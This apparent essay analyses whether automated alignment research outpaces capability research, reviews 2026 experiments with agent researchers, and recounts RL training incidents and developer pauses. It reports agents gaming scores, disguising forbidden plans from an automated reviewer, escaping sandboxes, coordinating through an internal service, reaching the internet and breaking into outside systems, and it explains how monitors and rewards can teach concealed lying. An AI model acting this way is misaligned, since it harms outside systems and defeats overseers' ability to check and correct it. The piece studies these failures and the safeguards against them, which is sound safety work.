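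Greenblatt and Stastny want to hand over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, meaning to pretend to be aligned while working towards other goals. A stronger AI would work faster, but they don't think this matters much because people need months to prepare a safe handover anyway. Suppose the preparation takes four months and the AI then has to do what would take people two years. An AI 20 times faster than people would finish in about five weeks, bringing the total to about five months. One 500 times faster would finish in a day and a half, bringing the total to about four months.

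An AI's skills don't all improve together. It might become superhuman at programming well before it can tell whether an argument about alignment makes sense. Developers would then have to wait for an AI that could judge such arguments, and it would be more dangerous in every other respect. Safety research also needs skills such as reasoning about confusing concepts, anticipating safety problems and making good decisions when feedback is poor. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore propose developing the skills that safety research needs earlier, relative to more dangerous ones. They would like to avoid speeding up the dangerous skills at all, but concede that some general acceleration might be unavoidable.

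Much of the training would be RL. Forecasting and games with high uncertainty require good judgement and are easy to score, so training on them might improve research ability too. Developers could also build environments that closely resemble safety research and pay people to grade the results. Or they could test which kinds of training carry over best to research and scale those up. All of this could use existing algorithms.

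However, the handover might require an AI that learns from limited data as efficiently as the best human experts. That would be a new kind of learner, and because it could train on far more experience than a human gets in a lifetime, it might quickly become superhuman at most things. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that deference doesn't require such an AI, but they aren't confident. If they are wrong, their strategy needs much the same kind of breakthrough as Cannell's does.

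They expect companies to do some of the work for commercial reasons, since customers want AI that can handle long and difficult tasks. Companies have much less reason to improve an AI's judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check soon. This is a good argument for safety researchers to work on such skills, but it also makes the side effects more important. If nobody else was about to improve AI's conceptual reasoning, safety researchers are also responsible for any speed-up the improvement causes in capability research.

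### Skill and trust

One critic commends Greenblatt and Stastny for stating the trade-off openly but thinks the proposal is a bad idea, partly because alignment and capability research share so many bottlenecks. It may also be impossible to train a narrow skill without improving broader ones. For example, training on logic puzzles has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The critic also argues that people can't consistently say that laboratories have neglected conceptual reasoning, and that it should be easy to improve, while claiming that laboratories have already found all the easy improvements.

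The critic thinks trustworthiness will be scarcer than skill. Models still flatter their users and depart from the behaviour their developers intended. Companies will want models that are good at research anyway, so safety researchers would do better to work directly on making models trustworthy. The critic isn't certain that the proposal is harmful on balance, and would reconsider if someone showed that a narrow skill could improve without any wider effect.

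A hypothetical calculation shows how skill and trust interact. If AI can do a share $p$ of some research $s$ times faster than people, work that used to take $T$ years takes

$$T\left(1-p+\frac{p}{s}\right)$$

Suppose alignment and dangerous AI each need 10 more years of research, and AI does its share 10 times faster. The table shows what happens as AI becomes able to do more of the work, ignoring any steps that have to happen in sequence.

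| What AI can do | Share of capability work | Share of alignment work | Dangerous AI takes (years) | Alignment takes (years) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Research with measurable results | 80% | 40% | 2.8 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Conceptual research as well | 90% | 80% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| The same, but nobody can trust its conceptual work on alignment | 90% | 40% | 1.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 |

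I made up the shares, but the pattern is informative.

Between the second and third rows, conceptual skill speeds up both kinds of research and still narrows the gap, so shared bottlenecks alone don't refute Greenblatt and Stastny. In the last row, the same skill makes the gap larger than in any earlier row, because only capability research benefits. Capability researchers can manage with less trust, since a bad idea usually shows up as a model that performs worse.

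### When alignment research has a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI on alignment research with measurable results. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth).

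Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, receive a score and try again. It was not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

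A model that goes from 60% to 90% therefore scores 0.75. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Across the ten failures, the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap, with 82% for deception. For every failure, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported in *A3* that an earlier agent had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

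The comparison with people is less convincing. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, although the best human idea closed at least half of it.

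Chen and colleagues also ran an early test of OpenAI's 2022 proposal to have a model help align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive but weaker evidence than the main experiment, because Sonnet was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the score. The unfinished model had also already received some alignment training. The researchers did not check in any of the experiments whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks, which a developer might well run next.

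The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to see if random variation would raise its score. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI that pursued reward more strongly could tamper with the scoring or choose only its luckiest runs.

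Another version of the paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes the result more accurately. The agents could make progress because people had already identified each failure and built tests for it. Some failures have no test because they first appear in the most capable models or seemed too minor to test for in weaker ones. This is a good reason for safety researchers to work with frontier models, but access to an already trained model would be enough.

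Frontier models already help to build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much. On this view, automating alignment research is a way to keep up with AI development, which is already accelerating.

### When it doesn't

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data in tables differ from what a model expects. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

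They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

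AI reviewers had noticed many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. This somewhat supports OpenAI's assumption that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress if its reviews were used as the reward in RL. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or reject everything. A reliable reviewer would be just as useful for training AI to do capability research.

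The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. In a second run on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. The agents failed in much the same way on a question close to alignment and on one further from it, which for now fits the critic's view that the same weaknesses hold back different kinds of research.

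### Does alignment gain more than capability?

None of these experiments shows that AI speeds up alignment research more than capability research. Chen and colleagues measured progress on alignment failures but didn't give the same agents a comparable capability problem. Their method would also work on one if someone replaced the safety benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks and let the agents search for ways to make the model more capable.

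Kirgis and colleagues list similar projects, in which agents beat their human baselines at training small language models efficiently or improved the tools that automated researchers use. They also say that nobody knows how much of frontier development is such measurable work and how much needs open-ended research. In the table above, the gain to capability research depends largely on the measurable share.

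Some results are hard to classify as either alignment or capabilities research. Anthropic reports that its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This matters for alignment because it is a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The same methods are also a way to improve a strong model's performance when good training data are scarce.

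The companies' own claims don't settle the question either. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. That training is part of making a product, and the 81-page document on the new models' safety and capabilities doesn't mention Sol's contribution.

OpenAI's ambitions have also grown since 2022, when it wanted AI with human-level skill in the fields that alignment research requires. OpenAI's *Hello World* describes the company's research as finding out how to safely develop increasingly capable AI, particularly AI capable of recursive self-improvement (improving itself or building better successors). An essay on OpenAI's website says that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. It calls for extreme caution and says the company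 will hold back further scaling if necessary.

Chen and colleagues suspect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas in 30-minute runs, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. To find out which side gains more, researchers would have to give the same agents matched alignment and capability problems and measure how much time they save, after subtracting the time people spend checking the results. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that, for some conceptual work, checking a project that would take people several years to do could itself take them many months or even years.

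## Harm from the training runs themselves

The danger discussed so far is that other developers will adopt a new training method without its safety part. But a training run can also do harm before anyone has published or copied the method. For example, a system in training might break into another company's computers. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their RL training because they feared accidents of this kind.

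Preventing accidents during training requires different precautions from limiting the spread of RL methods. Secrecy slows the spread of a method but doesn't make a training run safer, and outsiders can't check precautions that are kept secret. If ten companies already train similar systems, an eleventh company's run hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives, but it adds its own chance of an accident. The argument that someone else would soon have built the same system therefore does little to address the risk of accidents. A strategy that uses only existing RL methods causes little spread, but it can still require a dangerous run if the model is capable enough.

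### Why RL runs can cause accidents

In RL, a model acts while it learns, and many tasks now give it a working computer with a command line, a browser and a way to install software. Its actions during training can therefore cause harm outside the training system, unlike a wrong prediction in pretraining.

Reward can also favour means that nobody intended, and faulty tasks make this worse. DeepSeek's algorithm GRPO, which compares 16 attempts at the same task, shows why. If the task is impossible and every attempt fails honestly, the model learns nothing. If one attempt cheats and earns 1, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.242, so the cheating attempt gets

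$$A = \frac{1 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx 3.87$$

This is more than twice the 1.73 that each correct answer received when 4 of the 16 succeeded. The model therefore learns either nothing or how to cheat from an impossible task. OpenAI and Anthropic may use other algorithms, but any algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely tends to have the same effect.

OpenAI gives two examples from training in its technical report on a July 2026 security incident. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that had no option for doing so. It took control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded.

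Finally, the model changes during the run, so the results of a safety test on the first day may no longer hold three weeks later. When OpenAI reviewed the runs that produced the main model in the incident, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one run, agents also increasingly probed the systems around them. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents hardly changed, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

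The risk of harm also grows with the number of attempts. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in one attempt out of 100,000. A run with two million attempts will contain about 20 such cases, and a monitor that catches 95% of them will miss about one.

### Events during training

At OpenAI, the first serious warnings came in May 2026, during training. One agent needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't access them, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended that. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to break into an internal service that supplied software to agents. It failed, but four days later an agent in another run used the same service to leave a note asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By late May some agents had used the service to get onto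 the internet, and an internal team noticed part of this at the time.

Anthropic also reported problems with its training tasks, but these were bad habits in its models rather than attacks on anyone's systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of RL on its model Mythos Preview in February. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic changed the tasks and went back to a copy of the model from before it picked up these habits.

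By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could get by cheating. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

### Events during testing

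The incident OpenAI investigated happened during an evaluation, not a training run. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. In July, agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet, where they looked for the answers to the test. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended.

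The model that did most of this was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety check before release would have come too late or not happened at all. Staff also could have stopped earlier. On June 27 an alert led them to agents misusing the internal software service during the same kind of evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to end the evaluation.

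Impossible tasks played a large part here too. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Although the harm happened during testing, training seems to have contributed to it. The agents that started a new message board in July had trained while the earlier one existed. OpenAI also found that training had occasionally rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. The test conditions also mattered. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers.

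In three incidents the same summer, also during testing, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator had left it open by mistake, which made the incidents possible. Anthropic suspects that faulty training environments were partly responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies have pointed to their RL environments as a source of the problem.

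Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't behave nearly as badly. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much rewarded cheating contributed to the summer's trouble, because all 80 environments had the fault and an ordinary training run contains far fewer faulty ones. Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause.

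Things can also go wrong in a third setting, ordinary work inside a company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and then restored limited access.

### The pauses and how they ended

The companies stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time:

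| Developer and date | What stopped | What changed before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL environments, for about a month | Every repaired environment had to pass a new review |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | RL on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | Its largest planned RL run | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
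| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks | A monitor for escape attempts; some environments still needed review |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Offline environments, which OpenAI's strongest models tried to break out of |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the August pauses. OpenAI cited the July incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks on well-protected systems without human guidance. It had kept doing smaller training runs to gather evidence before the largest one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the large run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. In Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic said its own pause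 gave it time to strengthen its sandboxes and install real-time monitoring.

In September, after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening containment, a configuration error let a model reach the live internet during a training run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken days to notice anything. Monitoring limited the damage, but containment had failed again, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

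By October 23, OpenAI had described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how frontier training would resume with stronger defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, gives more detail on the conditions: frontier models now train without live internet access, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

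Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that pacing AI development should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay. The pauses mostly fit that description, but the companies set the standards themselves and decided when they had met them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports Toner's argument, also warns that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last.

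### What a developer would have to show

Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe these in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop. This matters for RL because the July prototype caused harm without becoming a product.

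OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues "any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI treats a full safety case as a long-term aim and admits that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as in aviation. Its guidelines cover RL training only, not the later use of the model. A developer would have to show roughly the following:

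- **The tasks don't teach bad behaviour.** AI agents and people check them for faults, and graders penalise models that exploit the environment.
- **The model is behaving acceptably so far.** The developer measures its alignment, checks whether it recognises when it is being tested, and sets thresholds that block the run.
- **Its written reasoning remains useful evidence.** Automated graders can't see the reasoning, because a model that earned reward for harmless-looking thoughts might learn to hide the others.
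- **It can't get out.** Recent versions of the model try to escape from the sandbox so that the developer can fix the gaps.
- **Somebody will notice if it tries.** Monitors watch the run, alert staff and can pause it automatically, and the model can't alter the records.
- **People can object and stop.** Staff write down their objections in advance, senior leaders approve the run, and the developer can return to an earlier version of the model.

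The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the technical measures. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the people who would approve a run. The developer would also have to describe the remaining risk and investigate any incident.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the model wherever monitoring was applied. A developer also can't complete the whole case before training starts, because the best test of the sandbox uses a model that the run produces. The developer would have to update the case as the model becomes more capable, which is perhaps why OpenAI refers to documentation before *continuing* a run.

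The evidence that a model is well aligned is probably the weakest part. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. Results for one model may not hold for its successor. In tests based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. A few weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was more deceptive than Astra and more willing to go ahead without permission. OpenAI therefore relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment.

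Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the methods of safety engineering transfer easily to highly capable AI. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system whose safety they want to show. If they draw it too tightly, they miss risks they are responsible for. In the July incident, for example, a shared software service that would have looked like part of the background turned out to be a way out. Drawing the boundary correctly would require knowing what the model can use, and a more capable model will find uses that its developers didn't foresee.

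thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. That seems right for training in particular, since a blocked attempt can still reveal what the model has learned to try.

Outsiders have begun to check some of this. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test, among other things, the claim that training didn't encourage models to undermine their developers. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but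 says it falls short of OpenAI head Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### When the run is for alignment research

Suppose researchers want to find out whether fixes for bad behaviour survive extensive RL on other tasks, a question Chen and colleagues left open. They give a frontier model a new reward for honesty and then train it on difficult computer tasks for three weeks. They don't plan to sell the model. Should they have to meet the same conditions as a company training its next product?

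Training runs for alignment research clearly need the same containment and monitoring as other runs, because the model has the same abilities and tools whatever the researchers hope to learn. The July incident shows the danger of making exceptions. OpenAI was running that evaluation to help design safeguards, which was part of the reason some protections were off.

The researchers can't cite their run's honesty reward as evidence that the run is safer than most, because they are doing the experiment to find out whether that reward works. Anthropic's model learned to exploit a reward of this kind.

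Other alignment experiments can't meet every condition as written. Studying how models learn to cheat requires tasks that allow cheating, such as Anthropic's 80 environments. Researchers training a model to reason honestly might want the grader to read its reasoning. Forbidding all such work would be a mistake, but researchers should make up for the missing safeguard elsewhere, for example by using a weaker model or having another AI simulate the results of the first model's actions. A closed simulated world of the kind Cannell proposes could also help, as could limits built into the training procedure.

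Some conditions are easier to meet when a training run is for alignment research. An experiment needs a model only capable enough to show the effect being studied, whereas a company usually wants its product to be as capable as possible. Researchers could start with a small model, remove tools the experiment doesn't need, and stop as soon as they have an answer. This advantage is much smaller if the effect appears only in the most capable models.

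The purpose also matters in deciding whether the remaining risk is worth taking. It is reasonable to accept a little more risk for knowledge that could prevent a disaster than for a slightly better product. But the researchers have an interest in the decision, and the people whose computers a runaway agent might attack have no say in it. A looser standard for alignment work would also give companies a reason to describe ordinary capability work as alignment.

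In August, many of OpenAI's training and evaluation jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first but still applied the new security requirements to it, which was a better way to favour that work than exempting it.

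## Separating research on values from research on capability

Alignment researchers could avoid many of these risks if they could study an AI's values without making it more capable. Companies could still use the results, but the research would do little to bring dangerous AI closer. This requires a way to tell research on values from research on capability. People have tried to distinguish the two by which part of the system the research changes, what the training rewards, and how finished models score on tests.

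### How the brain computes reward and how it learns

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes how a system computes its reward from how the reward then changes the system. He gives the example of AlphaZero, which would become superhuman at the board game Reversi with one reward. If somebody reversed that reward, it would instead become superhuman at "Anti-Reversi", in which the aim is to lose. Choosing between these rewards takes no knowledge of how to build a better learner.

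Byrnes argues in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* that the brain has a similar division. More than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, belongs to what he calls the Learning Subsystem, which starts out producing useless signals and learns from experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which contains inborn reactions and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. On this view, the cortex runs roughly similar learning algorithms in humans and squirrels, but a human's brainstem rewards high social status while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

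Intelligence seems to come mostly from the learning part of the brain. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with that part, makes up 87% of a human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 22% of a frog's. These proportions are suggestive, but they don't measure how much the rewards matter.

Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce compassion and other social instincts before anyone works out how the cortex learns, ideally long before. If researchers understand the cortex first, developers would have an algorithm powerful enough for AGI and no idea how to make it care about people. He thinks the field is heading that way. Almost all neuroscientists with a talent for AI study the cortex and other learning areas. The cortex is probably also easier to understand, because its structure is fairly uniform, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds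 of peculiar circuits that each do a specific job.

The same reasoning can help decide which tools to support, such as connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. A map of a person's cortex mostly records what that person has learned and gives only indirect clues about the learning algorithm, while a map of the hypothalamus shows inborn circuits directly. Byrnes therefore expects better maps to help research on values much more than research on capability, and supports making them.

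This is a good example of differential progress because it identifies particular research that should come first and gives a reason. But it depends on Byrnes's account of the brain, and he acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, partly because they define the term differently.

### A reward for not getting caught

Even when developers have a learning algorithm, specifying the right reward is hard. Suppose they give an AI a negative reward for lying. The reward function can penalize only lies that are detected, so in practice the AI gets a negative reward for being caught.

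For example, suppose an agent has made a mistake. It gets a reward of 0 if it admits the mistake, 1 if it lies and isn't caught, and −4 if a reviewer catches the lie. Reviewers catch half of all clumsy lies but only 5% of careful ones. The average reward is −1.5 for a clumsy lie and 0.75 for a careful one, so training teaches the agent to lie carefully. The developers would have to raise the penalty from 4 to more than 19 before honesty earned a higher average reward than careful lying, and no penalty would discourage a lie that reviewers never catch.

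Better detection helps, but when developers punish the lies they catch, the remaining lies are harder to detect. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a hypothetical AI whose developers repeatedly catch and punish its misbehaviour. Each round makes the AI more patient or harder to catch, but no better aligned.

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the AI visibly does and on the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, and that such rewards will eventually produce AI that schemes. He makes this claim mainly about brain-like AGI, but thinks it would also apply to language models if most of their competence came from RL.

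People can refuse to do wrong even when they won't be caught. Byrnes imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a series of deals that nobody else will ever know about, each worse than the last. By day 10, he can press a button that destroys a planet of billions of happy aliens, and in return his spouse will get a small bubble tea. He would refuse, but an AI that had earned reward every time it broke a rule undetected would have learned to accept.

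Byrnes's explanation is that human social drives respond to thoughts as well as events. If you see a big spider and close your eyes, you stay frightened, because thinking about the spider sets off much the same reaction as seeing it. Similarly, you can feel bad about a friend's suffering from far away, or proud when you imagine what your friends would think of you. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if many people gave themselves this imagined approval 10,000 times a day. The approval gives them a reason to behave well when nobody is watching.

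An AI developer could imitate this by computing the reward from the learner's internal activity. But a model rewarded for harmless-looking thoughts may learn to hide its other thoughts, a problem OpenAI wants to avoid by keeping automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning. The developer would also need to know how the learner represents friends, promises and lies. So the rewards that Byrnes finds most promising are also the hardest to design without studying the learner.

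### When a better reward makes a better learner

Another problem with the line between reward and learner is that some rewards, most obviously curiosity, make an agent more capable. Researchers got RL agents to succeed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are rare, by also rewarding them for encountering something new. Byrnes thinks an AGI that starts out knowing nothing will need a reward like this, at least early in training. Later it can seek out information because it has learned that information is useful. It may also need an inborn tendency to pay attention to people and language, since curiosity alone might leave it endlessly studying things like the shapes of clouds.

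He puts compassion and guilt in a different category, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but still understand the world perfectly well. So by his own account, research on the reward function includes some capability research.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell provided an especially clear example in 1999, called potential-based shaping. They add a bonus to the ordinary reward whenever the agent moves from a state $s$ to a state $s'$:

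$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the usual discount on later rewards, and $\Phi$, the potential, is the designer's estimate of how promising a state is.

Suppose an agent in a corridor earns 1 when it reaches the end and 0 for every other step, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Let $\Phi$ be the optimal value, which is the discounted reward the agent would get if it walked straight to the end. One step away this is 1, two steps away it is 0.9, three steps away 0.81, and four steps away 0.729. At the end itself it is 0, since there is nothing left to earn. An agent three steps away can go forward or back:

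| Step | Reward without shaping | Bonus from shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, to two steps away | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 |
| Back, to four steps away | 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.154 |

Shaping lets the agent tell from the immediate reward which step was right, which it couldn't do otherwise. This holds everywhere in the corridor because each correct step has a total reward of 0, including the last one, where the bonus of −1 cancels the reward of 1, and each step back has a negative total reward. An agent that looks only one step ahead can therefore find its way. Without shaping, an agent moving at random in a corridor 100 steps long would need about 10,000 moves on average to reach the end for the first time, and it would get no feedback until then.

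The bonus doesn't change which behaviour is best. Over a whole journey, the discounted bonuses cancel except for the potential of the starting state:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every route from the same starting point therefore loses the same amount (0.81 from three steps away), so the best route does not change.

A less carefully designed bonus can change the agent's goal. If the designer gave 0.5 for every step forward and subtracted nothing for steps back, an agent three steps from the end could collect about 2.63 by going forward and back forever, but only about 2.17 by walking to the end.

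Potential-based shaping is thus capability research that changes only the reward function, since it lets a designer make an agent learn much faster without changing its goal. The corridor example makes shaping look more powerful than it usually is, because a designer who knew the optimal values would already have solved the problem. In practice the designer has to guess $\Phi$, and a bad guess can slow learning down. The theorem also covers only optimal policies, so an agent that hasn't learned one may behave differently with shaping than without.

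An AI's values can also depend on its learning algorithm. Many RL agents use a learned value function to choose between plans, and that function may disagree with the reward. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be rewarding, but they judge the plan before experiencing a reward that could change their minds. He discusses the idea of no longer updating an AI's desires before they fit the errors in its reward function too closely. This would change the learning algorithm in order to shape the AI's values. He thinks stopping all such updates after a set time would be too crude.

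Byrnes has a good reply to the worry that research on rewards will speed up dangerous AI. He thinks a fairly simple reward function would be enough to produce a misaligned AI far more capable than any human. If so, developers who only want capability don't need to know how compassion works, and publishing an explanation of it wouldn't bring dangerous AI much closer.

I find this convincing for research on compassion, but not for all work on rewards. It's also a claim about agents that learn from scratch. But capability researchers badly want good rewards for today's language models, which is why laboratories buy RL environments with grading rubrics. A researcher who found a reliable way to reward good legal advice would help those laboratories, even if the work changed only the reward function.

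The more serious objection to studying rewards alone is that nobody can test a reward function without a learner. A reward often looks sensible until an agent tries to maximise it. In the racing game *Coast Runners*, an agent that was rewarded for scoring points learned to drive its boat in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. Once researchers see this, they can change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this debugging to keep working until an agent can plan well enough to hide its intentions from people who would correct them. Tests on weak learners will therefore find many faults but may miss the most important one.

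Some of the work can be done on paper, without running an AI. For example, if part of an AI's reward comes from human feedback, a powerful AI might force people to give good feedback. Byrnes also sketches an AI that rates each plan on two questions: will there be lots of paperclips, and will humans remain in control? The second question covers the whole course of the plan, so the AI can't score well by seizing control now and giving it back later. He describes the sketch as stripped down, and it doesn't explain how to train an AI to ask the questions sincerely.

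Humans are another source of evidence, because they are capable learners with an evolved reward function, and some of them are kind. But not all of them are, and they only show how that reward function works in agents with human abilities.

### Approval and success

Research on values can be separated from research on capability by what the training rewards, rather than by which part of the system was changed. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* draws the line between RLHF, which rewards approval, and open-ended RL, which rewards success. On this view, a model learns most of what it knows in pretraining. Rewarding approval mostly encourages it to use that knowledge helpfully, while rewarding success at hard problems pushes it to develop new abilities.

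DeepSeek's results fit this fairly well. Rewards for correct answers raised R1-Zero's AIME mathematics score by more than 60 percentage points, while the stage of R1's training that introduced preference rewards added less than 2. The comparison is imperfect because the preference rewards came late and were used only briefly, but we would expect a larger gain if they improved mathematical ability as much as rewards for correct answers do.

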